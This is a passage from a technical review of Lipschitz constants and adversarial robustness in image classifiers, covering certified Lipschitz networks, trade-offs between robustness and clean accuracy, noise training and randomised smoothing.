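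Convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours, are harder to handle. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1 (assuming the image wraps around at its edges). Such a convolution only shifts the image and may also flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Removing the shifts lowered its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

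The activation function must also preserve differences. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it erases any change in a neuron that is off. GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2019, sorts the values within small groups of neurons. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of the vector. LipNeXt also preserves the length, by taking the absolute value of three quarters of its neurons and leaving the rest unchanged.

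Finally, these networks need a loss that encourages large margins, because a Lipschitz constant of 1 with a margin near zero gives a valid but useless certificate. A common choice penalises every training image whose margin is below √2·ε, where ε is the target radius. Ordinary cross-entropy is less suitable, because a network with a constant of 1 can't keep lowering it by enlarging its outputs. Brau and colleagues describe a version of cross-entropy with an adjustable temperature. Raising the temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

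### Certified accuracy up to 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) identifies Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the current best families of methods for certified robustness to Euclidean perturbations. Randomised smoothing certifies robustness by adding noise and running the network thousands of times per image, while a Lipschitz network needs only one run.

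Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The earlier networks include one built with the Cayley transform (2021), AOL (2022), which rescales the columns of each weight matrix so that the matrix never stretches a vector, and BRONet (2025), which builds its orthogonal layers from reflections. The usual test radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. A perturbation of length 36/255 could change one colour value by 36 levels, or 1,296 values by one level each.

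| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

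The last two rows add training images generated by a diffusion model. These images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 0.42 by 12 percentage points, far more than the gain from BRONet to LipNeXt in either setting. Brau and colleagues report an estimate by Prach and Lampert that doubling the training set adds about 5% of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each further gain of that size would require doubling the data again.

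AOL shows that results at a single radius can be misleading. Without generated images, it has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.42 but the lowest clean accuracy. Improvements in clean accuracy also don't carry over fully to larger radii. The LipNeXt network in the last row has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet and beats it by 5.5 points on clean images, but by only 1.3 points at radius 0.42.

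Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks on ImageNet for two radii. At a radius of 0.14, their largest model certified 41.2% of images and had a clean accuracy of 57.0%. BRONet had certified 37.6% with a clean accuracy of 49.3%, or 40.7% and 52.3% when trained with generated images. LipNeXt used no generated images here, but its half-point lead in certified accuracy over the better BRONet is small given that it had 2 billion parameters to BRONet's 86 million. The improvement is clearer at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images with a clean accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for the earlier LiResNet.

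These results are for convolutional networks and similar designs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii, which is consistent with how hard it is to bound the Lipschitz constant of self-attention.

The certificates also depend on the software that computes them. Brau and colleagues recount that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the original code for one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified. One general risk comes from power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Rounding in low-precision arithmetic, which LipNeXt uses to speed up training,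 can also push a layer's constant slightly above 1.

### Can a constant-1 network represent enough?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, accept that classifiers with strong Lipschitz guarantees exist, but object to the usual way of obtaining the constant, which is to multiply the layers' norms together. Keeping this product small prevents a ReLU network from representing some simple functions, including some whose true Lipschitz constant is small.

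The absolute value |x| is the standard example. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), with spectral norm √2. The second layer adds the two values and also has spectral norm √2. The product of the two norms is therefore 2. Scaling the layers down until the product is 1 changes the function to |x|/2.

No other choice of weights fixes this, and neither does adding layers. Because no layer can stretch a change in its input, the network can have a slope of 1 or −1 only if every layer preserves the full length of a small change. ReLU does this only if every neuron that responds to the change is on. For |x|, this has to hold at both x = −1 and x = 1. But the input to a first-layer neuron is a linear function of x, so a neuron that is on at both points is also on everywhere between them. The first layer is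 therefore linear between −1 and 1. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the whole network is linear between −1 and 1 and cannot compute |x|.

This proof is valid, but it relies on ReLU switching neurons off. GroupSort avoids the problem and can compute |x| exactly with two linear layers of norm 1. The first layer sends x to (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting this pair in descending order gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

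Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with bounded norms can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as one likes without exceeding that function's Lipschitz constant. However, Brau and colleagues note that the proof uses the max norm and doesn't immediately extend to the Euclidean distance used in most robustness certificates.

Another option is to keep ReLU and change how the layers connect. A residual layer adds its input back to its output. In one dimension, one residual design with a Lipschitz constant of 1 computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is x for negative x and −x for positive x, and so equals −|x|. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any scalar function with a constant of 1 on a closed, bounded set of inputs. The objection of Huster and colleagues therefore applies to plain stacks of ReLU layers, not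 to Lipschitz networks in general.

Both approximation results cover networks with a single output, which is enough for two classes. A classifier with ten or 1,000 logits would need an equivalent result for several outputs, which nobody has established, according to Brau and colleagues.

Béthune and co-authors reply that a classifier needs only the right decision boundary, and that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can realise any boundary. With two classes, each point can be scored by its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. If two points are on the same side, their scores differ by at most the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, their scores differ by the sum of their distances to the boundary. The straight line between them crosses the boundary, so this sum is at most the length of the line. The score therefore has a Lipschitz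 constant of 1, and its sign gives every point its original label.

The approximation result for residual networks extends this to actual networks. If a network's output is within 0.01 of this score everywhere, the two can classify a point differently only if it lies within 0.01 of the boundary. The certificate would also be nearly perfect, because the score equals the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to achieve this by keeping the slope of the score at exactly 1.

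Dividing the logits of an ordinary classifier by its finite Lipschitz constant L gives a classifier with a constant of 1 and the same decision boundary, so it has the same adversarial examples. A constant of 1 therefore does not restrict which labels a classifier can give. But if the boundary passes within 0.07 of an image, no certificate for that image can exceed 0.07, even when the constant is 1. A useful certificate also requires the boundary to stay far from the data.

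How far the decision boundary can stay from the data depends partly on the task. *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) shows that reaching a given loss requires a minimum Lipschitz constant. This minimum depends only on the loss function and the data, so changing the activation or architecture can't lower it. The result is consistent with the argument about boundaries because the paper's classifier predicts class probabilities. This fixes the scale of its outputs, so dividing them by L would raise the loss.

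The approximation theorems also don't establish how large a network must be, or whether training on a limited number of images will find the right function. With generated images and twice as many parameters, LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.0% to 92.7% under the same constraint, so an inability to represent the classes can't explain most of the earlier errors. At a radius of 0.42, the larger network still certified only 55.8% of images. Its main remaining problem on CIFAR-10 is keeping the boundary far enough from the images it already classifies correctly.

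## Are adversarially robust networks smoother, and what does smoothness cost?

Most image classifiers that resist attack come from adversarial training, and they are smoother even though this training sets no explicit limit on the Lipschitz constant L. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the measured local Lipschitz constant about 16-fold. But two networks with nearly the same local constant had 21% and 44% accuracy under the same attack, so the constant alone doesn't determine how robust a network is. Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images, and researchers disagree about whether this is inevitable.

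### Are the classes too close together?

If some images of cats and dogs were almost identical, no classifier could label them all correctly and also ignore small changes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this explains the loss of accuracy. For every image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance by the max norm. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair was 0.212 apart, so any two images from different classes differ by at least 54 levels out of 255 in at least one colour value. Attacks on CIFAR-10 usually change each value by at most 8 levels, or 0.031. The attack regions around two images therefore don't touch if the images are more than 16 levels apart, and even the closest pair is more than three times that far apart.

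The other datasets also exceeded the required distance. SVHN had the smallest margin, with a minimum distance of 0.094 against a required 0.062. Before measuring these distances, Yang and colleagues excluded three of the 73,257 SVHN images and a handful from Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet. These images were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels.

They then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. The classifier gives each class a score equal to the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. A cat photograph from the dataset has a "cat" score of 0 and a "dog" score of at least 2. A perturbation of size r changes any distance by at most r, so the "cat" score stays at or below 1 and the "dog" score stays at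 or above 1. The classifier therefore still chooses "cat", except for a possible tie in the extreme case. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 if r is 0.1.

This proves that such a classifier exists, but constructing it requires knowing every image of every class in advance. Separation also implies little about learning. In the same paper, Yang and colleagues assigned random labels to the images and repeated the search. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 fell to 0.125 between training images and 0.098 between test and training images, both still above 0.062. By the same reasoning, a robust and accurate classifier exists for these random labels too, yet nobody could learn to predict random labels for new images.

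Yang and colleagues also trained ordinary network architectures on the training and test images together. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network labelled 100% of the test images correctly, and 99.99% under attack. The architecture can therefore represent a suitable function, at least on these images, but how to find one from the training images alone is an open problem.

Their argument is partly a reply to Tsipras and colleagues, who constructed a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. One feature in that task usually matches the label, and many others are each weakly correlated with it, averaging r for one class and −r for the other. An accurate classifier has to combine the weak features, but an attacker who can shift each of them by 2r can make them all indicate the wrong class. Yang and colleagues object that the classes overlap in this task, and that the result only holds for attacks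 at least as large as the distance between the class averages. Typical attacks on images are much smaller than the distances between classes. I think this reply refutes the claim that the conflict is unavoidable for these datasets, but it doesn't establish how much data a network needs to avoid it.

### Local constants under different training methods

Yang and colleagues next compared networks trained in several ways. Gradient regularisation penalises the gradient of the loss at each training image, without searching for an attack. Local linearity regularisation penalises the loss for curving near the image. TRADES, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a second term:

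loss(f(x), y) + β · max loss(f(x), f(x′)),

where y is the correct label and the maximum is over all images x′ within the attack radius of x. The first term penalises errors on clean images. The second compares the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed images and ignores the label, so it directly encourages a locally smooth function. A larger β gives it more weight. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, beating the runner-up by 11.41% in mean Euclidean perturbation distance.

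To measure smoothness, Yang and colleagues searched around each test image for the point with the highest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios over the images. They used the L1 norm for the output and the max norm for the input, so their numbers aren't comparable with Euclidean Lipschitz constants. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. The attack used for the table took 10 gradient steps, and a stronger one lowered most of the accuracies by a few points.

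| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Local constant | Generalisation gap | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Local linearity | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 | 16.3 | 49.9 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 | 14.8 | 44.6 |
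| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 22.4 | 14.2 | 47.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 | 14.5 | 42.7 |

Smoother networks are broadly more robust, and the standard network is by far the steepest and has no robustness. But gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 produced almost identical local Lipschitz constants, and TRADES was twice as robust. On Restricted ImageNet, the less smooth network was the more robust one. TRADES with β = 1 had a local constant of 2,145 and 79.9% accuracy under attack, while gradient regularisation had 887 and 62.1%.

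Output margins may explain these exceptions. Yang and colleagues didn't divide the local constants by the margins, and a flat function with tiny margins is still easy to fool. Even during training, gradient regularisation also reached only about 25% accuracy on attacked images, compared with 93% for adversarial training.

The gains in robustness also shrink as networks get smoother. Going from the standard network to TRADES with β = 1 cut the constant 15-fold and raised accuracy under attack by 43.7 points. Raising β from 1 to 6 more than halved the constant again, but raised accuracy under attack by only 4.9 points. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 halved the constant, left accuracy under attack almost unchanged and lowered clean accuracy from 90.8% to 88.9%.

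Whether more smoothness reduces accuracy depends partly on the size of the network. Yang and colleagues trained a small and a larger network on MNIST. When they raised β from 1 to 6, the small network's clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.5%, and its accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. It also fitted its training data less well. The larger network's clean accuracy stayed at 99.6%, and its accuracy under attack rose from 98.1% to 98.7%.

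### Generalisation gaps and dropout

The smoother networks generalised worse on CIFAR-10. The generalisation gap was 6.2 points with standard training and 16.3 with adversarial training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. Yang and colleagues contrast this with linear classifiers, for which a smaller Lipschitz constant gives larger margins and better generalisation.

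Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, and their results point more to the methods than to smoothness itself. With TRADES, raising β from 3 to 6 made the network smoother and narrowed the gap under attack from 47.7 to 42.7 points. On MNIST, the smoothest networks had almost no gap on clean images. The contrast with gradient regularisation is weaker than they suggest, since its gap on clean CIFAR-10 images was 14.2 points, about the same as for TRADES.

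If poor generalisation is the problem, a standard remedy such as dropout should help. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES with β = 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The local Lipschitz constant fell from 10.2 to 5.0, and the generalisation gap under attack shrank from 33.3 to 7.9 points.

On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES (β = 6) under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and lowered its local constant from 13.1 to 8.1. But it raised the constant of the adversarially trained network from 26.2 to 31.6 and slightly lowered its accuracy under attack, from 43.5% to 43.1%. Robust self-training, which combines the losses on clean and attacked images, also had a higher constant and was slightly less robust with dropout. Yang and colleagues write that dropout lowered the local constant for all methods, which is not true of the last two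 methods.

The dropout tests compared eight pairs of robustly trained networks across both datasets. In every pair, the smoother network was the more robust one. These comparisons are better than those between different training methods, because the networks in each pair were meant to differ only in dropout. However, each configuration was run only once, and some of the differences are small.

### Smoothness from layer to layer

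Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, repeated the comparison on networks from many research groups. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests each network with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks. They measured smoothness by searching around each of 256 images for the two points between which the output changed fastest. They did this for the whole network and for the part of it up to each intermediate layer.

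Among CIFAR-10 networks with the same 28-layer architecture, the standard one was the least smooth at every layer. The two most robust networks, by Gowal and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues, were the smoothest at the final layer, but in the middle layers they were less smooth than all the others except the standard network. Croce and colleagues suggest that the activation function may be responsible, because these two networks use Swish, which lacks ReLU's sharp kink.

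They then divided each layer's output by its length, so that only changes in its direction counted. All the robust networks now had constants of the same order of magnitude at every layer. This suggests that much of the reversal was a difference in scale, although constants of the same order can still differ several-fold. A robust network's intermediate features can be steep even when its final output is smooth, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse them.

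Croce and colleagues plotted the Lipschitz constant at the final layer against accuracy under attack for networks with various architectures, and found a clear relationship. This confirms the broad pattern in Yang and colleagues' results with more networks and stronger attacks. But it still compares finished networks that differ in architecture, training data and much else.

### Does smoothness cause the robustness?

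The margin certificate guarantees robustness when the Lipschitz constant is small enough relative to the output margin. But a robust network doesn't have to be smooth by the usual measure. Suppose we add 100 times the brightness of the top-left pixel to every logit. The gaps between the logits stay the same, so no label changes and exactly the same attacks succeed. However, the logits now change very quickly with that pixel, so the local Lipschitz constant is far larger.

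The correlation could also come from the training methods. TRADES penalises output changes within the attack radius, so it lowers local Lipschitz constants almost by design. Adversarial training fits the same label to many versions of an image, which also tends to bring their outputs closer together. Both methods also change the margins and the learned features, so comparing them with standard training can't isolate the effect of smoothness.

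Yang and colleagues, and Croce and colleagues, estimated smoothness with a gradient search much like the one an attack uses. If a network's gradients are misleading, both searches can fail, and the network can look smooth and robust when it is neither. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) avoids this problem when measuring smoothness by computing guaranteed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants. It compares a conventionally trained network with a robustly trained one at eight radii between 1/256 and 1/2, and finds that the bounds agree with how often attacks succeed. This makes it less likely that the link between smoothness and robustness is a measurement error, but comparing two networks can't separate the effect of smoothness from other effects of robust training.

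Experiments that deliberately change smoothness provide better evidence. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two simple networks with about 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but different upper bounds on L. The network with the smaller upper bound, 15.2, lost accuracy more gradually as the attack grew, and fooling it took larger perturbations. Clean accuracy doesn't explain this difference, but the networks' margins may still differ, and 45% is low for this dataset.

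*LipSSD* (2026) applies a similar idea to object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. It describes several versions of one detector, trained with different temperatures in the classification loss to tighten or relax the effective Lipschitz constraint. Tightening the constraint lowered clean accuracy and improved robustness. This graded response to a single setting is good evidence of a causal effect, although the temperature also changes how strongly training rewards large margins.

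It is easy to misjudge why a network is robust. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the usual last layer of a CIFAR-10 network with one that chooses the class whose reference vector is closest to the features. With ordinary training, the usual network's accuracy collapsed under a small attack, while the modified network's accuracy stayed high. Wang attributes this to distances being less sensitive than the usual scores to changes in the features, and argues that this also makes similar classes harder to tell apart.

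However, the choice of last layer can't explain this by itself. The squared distance from features z to a reference vector w is ‖z‖² − 2z·w + ‖w‖². The first term is the same for every class, so the closest reference vector is the one with the highest value of z·w − ‖w‖²/2. An ordinary last layer with weights w and an offset can compute this value, so it would give each image the same label as the distance-based layer and have the same adversarial examples. The difference must come from the features each network learned, or from how well the attack worked on each kind of score.

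A decisive experiment would compare networks with the same architecture, training images, clean accuracy and output margins, but different local Lipschitz constants. Matching the margins would not also match the constants. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have a large local constant at a point even when its margin there is large and its loss is low.

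The experiment would also need to compare networks that have the same ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant but differ in whether they were adversarially trained. If the adversarially trained ones still resisted attack better, smoothness could not be the whole explanation. The attack should differ from the search used to measure the constants, and each configuration needs several runs. None of the experiments above meets all these conditions.

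### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with that of standard networks. The table shows the robust networks' average shortfall in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack size | Robust networks | Shortfall against a matched architecture | Shortfall against the best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
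| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 29.5 |

The matched comparison is fairer, but about half of the matches use a related architecture rather than the same one. If we keep only exact matches, the shortfall on CIFAR-100 drops to 14.0 points and the others barely change. The standard accuracies also come from separate publications with their own training recipes. These figures therefore estimate the accuracy lost to robust training as a whole, and smoothness may account for only part of that loss.

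The loss of clean accuracy from robust training has shrunk over time. RobustBench lists the 2019 TRADES network at 84.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.1% under attacks of up to 8/255. By April 2026, the leading network had reached 93.7% and 73.7%, with 300 million synthetic images added to its training data. On CIFAR-100, the leading network had 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% under attack, with 50 million synthetic images.

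For ImageNet, Bunzel reports that the most robust network has 78.8% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% under attacks of up to 4/255. The second figure relies on AutoAttack alone and may be somewhat too high. The network uses a method called MeanSparse, and an attack adapted to that method lowered another MeanSparse network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 75.3% to 73.1%.

Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack have risen together, so the trade-off seen in 2019 was not a fixed limit. More data seems to have helped a great deal, as expected if poor generalisation is the main problem. Gowal and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without extra images, and Croce and colleagues list both versions. On CIFAR-10, the extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and accuracy under attack from 57.1% to 65.9%.

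Changing the training objective has sometimes achieved much less. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on a small 18-layer network. On CIFAR-10, a method from 2023 was 0.8 points more accurate than one from 2020 on clean images (81.9% vs. 81.1%), but 0.7 points less accurate under attack (49.4% vs. 50.1%).

For Euclidean attacks of length 0.5, Croce and colleagues found a robust CIFAR-10 network with 95.7% accuracy on clean images and 82.3% under attack, compared with 94.8% and zero for their standard network. A network can therefore be highly accurate and much more robust than a standard one. But the robust network was larger and had extra training data, so making it robust may still have lowered its clean accuracy.

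More data and computation may not close the remaining gap at 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolates from trained networks and predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Human accuracy on the attacked images was also about 90% in a small study, because roughly a tenth of these images no longer fitted their original labels. Yang and colleagues measured distances between existing images, which can't show whether a perturbed image still fits its label. If the human estimate is right, a network could reach 100% accuracy under these attacks only by giving about one attacked image in ten a label that no longer fits it.

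## How is robustness to random noise tied to smoothness?

A network's response to random noise depends on its average slope, while an attacker looks for the steepest direction. A smooth network is therefore stable under noise, but a network can be stable under noise and still be easy to fool. For an image of 150,528 numbers, random noise typically needs a Euclidean norm about 388 times that of the smallest successful attack to change the label. Training on noisy images does make a network less steep, and a vote over many noisy copies of an image gives a classifier with a proven Lipschitz constant, however steep the underlying network is.

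### Noise training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Suppose we add an independent Gaussian random number, with mean 0 and variance σ², to every input value. If this noise ε is small, the output changes by roughly J(x)ε. When we square this change and average it over the noise, the products of two different noise values average to 0 and each squared value averages to σ². This leaves

average of ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ² · ‖J(x)‖²_F.

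The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. For the matrix J = diag(3, 0.1), ‖J‖_F² = 9.01. Noise with σ = 0.1 then gives a mean squared change in the output of about 0.09, or a typical change of about 0.3.

Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that training with noise therefore acts like a penalty on the Jacobian. If the loss is the squared distance between the output and a target y, its average over small noise is approximately

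‖f(x) − y‖² + σ² · ‖J(x)‖²_F + σ² · Σ_k (f_k(x) − y_k) · Δf_k(x),

where Δf_k is the sum of the second derivatives of output k, one for each input value. The last term averages to zero when the network's output equals the average target at each input. What remains is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on steepness, and σ² sets its strength.

For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the same expansion gives a less uniform penalty. The penalty weights the slope of the logits by the uncertainty of the predicted probabilities, so it almost disappears on images that the network classifies with near certainty. The approximation also requires small noise. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97 on a photograph of 150,528 numbers, and the network is unlikely to behave linearly over that distance.

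### Average and worst directions

The gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits changes fastest along its gradient g. A perturbation of length r along g changes the gap by about r‖g‖. A random direction in d dimensions typically has a component of 1/√d along g, so random noise of the same length changes the gap by about r‖g‖/√d. For the photograph, √d is 388. If the gap is 3, the gradient has length 5 and the slope stays constant, the worst perturbation closes the gap at a length of 0.6. Random noise of that length typically changes the gap by 0.008.

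Noise training penalises the steepest direction. With a single output, the Jacobian has only one row, so its Frobenius norm equals its spectral norm. But the penalty is very weak, because the mean squared change from noise is 150,528 times smaller than the squared change from an attack of the same length. With several outputs, the averaging also hides how steep the steepest direction is. A Jacobian that stretches one direction by 10 has the same Frobenius norm as one that stretches 100 directions by 1, but an attack of a given length can change the output ten times as much with the first.

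Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor of √d also applies to the distance from an image to the decision boundary. If the nearest boundary point is 0.1 away and the boundary is flat enough, we typically have to travel on the order of 39 in a random direction to reach the boundary. They also considered an attacker who picks the worst perturbation within a random set of m dimensions. The required length is about √(d/m) times the shortest distance. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about 10 times as long as the shortest one, and this longer perturbation may still be invisible.

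They tested the mixed case on four image networks, using 1,000 images per network and between 1% and 25% of the dimensions. The average perturbation length was within 10% of the prediction in every case. They also restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes. The altered image looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

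The proof measures the flatness of the boundary by the largest ball that fits against it on either side. It requires the ball's radius to be more than 500 times the distance to the boundary when the attacker is confined to 1% of a photograph's dimensions, and far larger still for a single random direction. Fawzi and colleagues couldn't measure this radius directly, so they used the accuracy of their predictions and two-dimensional slices to infer that the boundaries are fairly flat. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), shows that the boundary near one image can look flat in some slices and highly curved in others, so the choice of slice matters. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) also derives the √d factor for linear classifiers under Gaussian noise and finds that such bounds predict the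 robustness of deep networks well.

### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

The factor of √d also works in the other direction. If a network makes even a few errors under large random noise, a much smaller adversarial perturbation probably exists. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For a flat boundary, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

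distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where μ is the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so that Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image when σ = 0.1. The noise has a typical length of 5.54, but the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of only 0.23.

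Ford and colleagues compared this formula with gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and searched for the nearest adversarial example. For most images, the distance to the example they found was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The error rate in noise therefore roughly accounted for how close the adversarial examples were, without assuming that the boundary was unusually folded.

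Individual images can differ a good deal. Under noise with σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to target any wrong class found an "indri" error at only 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put about 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side, so either the network often confuses this panda with an indri under noise or the boundary curves away.

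Errors in noise don't imply that there is an adversarial example near the clean image. For example, a classifier that is wrong only on inputs more than 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 image has no adversarial example within that distance, but it can still misclassify about 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, because about that many lie further away. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality instead limits how far the noisy copies can be from errors. If the error rate in noise is μ (below one half), at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, this distance is again 0.23. Ford and colleagues measured five networks and found all of them already close to this limit, so moving errors much further from noisy images would require fewer errors in noise.

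Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both increased the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise that the networks tolerated. Adversarial training had the larger effect on distance, while noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance. Ford and colleagues also found an exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations better but did no better in noise.

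In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial visual task in which they knew the true class boundary and could approximate training on unlimited data. Ordinary test errors were mostly near the true boundary, but adversarial examples existed almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to images that the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors were mostly near the true boundary.

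On real datasets, stability under noise has its own generalisation gap. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Noise training also helped with only some kinds of image damage. It raised an ImageNet network's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered its accuracy on foggy images from 60.0% to 54.0%. Fog shifts many pixels together, which independent noise very rarely does.

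Noise can also be used to check claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had appeared to work only because they made gradients uninformative, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. This test doesn't use a gradient search, so a defence can't pass it by making gradients uninformative.

### How voting over noise creates a smooth classifier

Randomised smoothing uses a trained network as a base classifier. To label an image, we add Gaussian noise to many copies of it, run the network on each copy, and choose the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) contains the robustness certificate in general use, which is tighter than earlier ones by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. The certificate holds for any network, even a steep or discontinuous one.

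The network's decision can be written as a function h(x) that is 1 if the network labels x "cat" and 0 otherwise. This function jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its average over noise, ĥ(x), is the share of noisy copies of x labelled "cat", which changes gradually as x moves. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that, for Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 1, ĥ has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, for any h with values between 0 and 1.

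Their proof starts from the fact that the slope of ĥ in a direction u equals the average of h(x + ε) times the component of ε along u. Since h is never larger than 1, the slope is at most the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, which is √(2/π). This bound can be halved because h is also never negative. The slope is then largest when h is 1 where the component is positive and 0 where it is negative, which gives 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. A step from 0 to 1 reaches this value, since its average over the noise is Φ(x), whose slope at zero is 0.40. For other noise levels, we divide these constants by σ.

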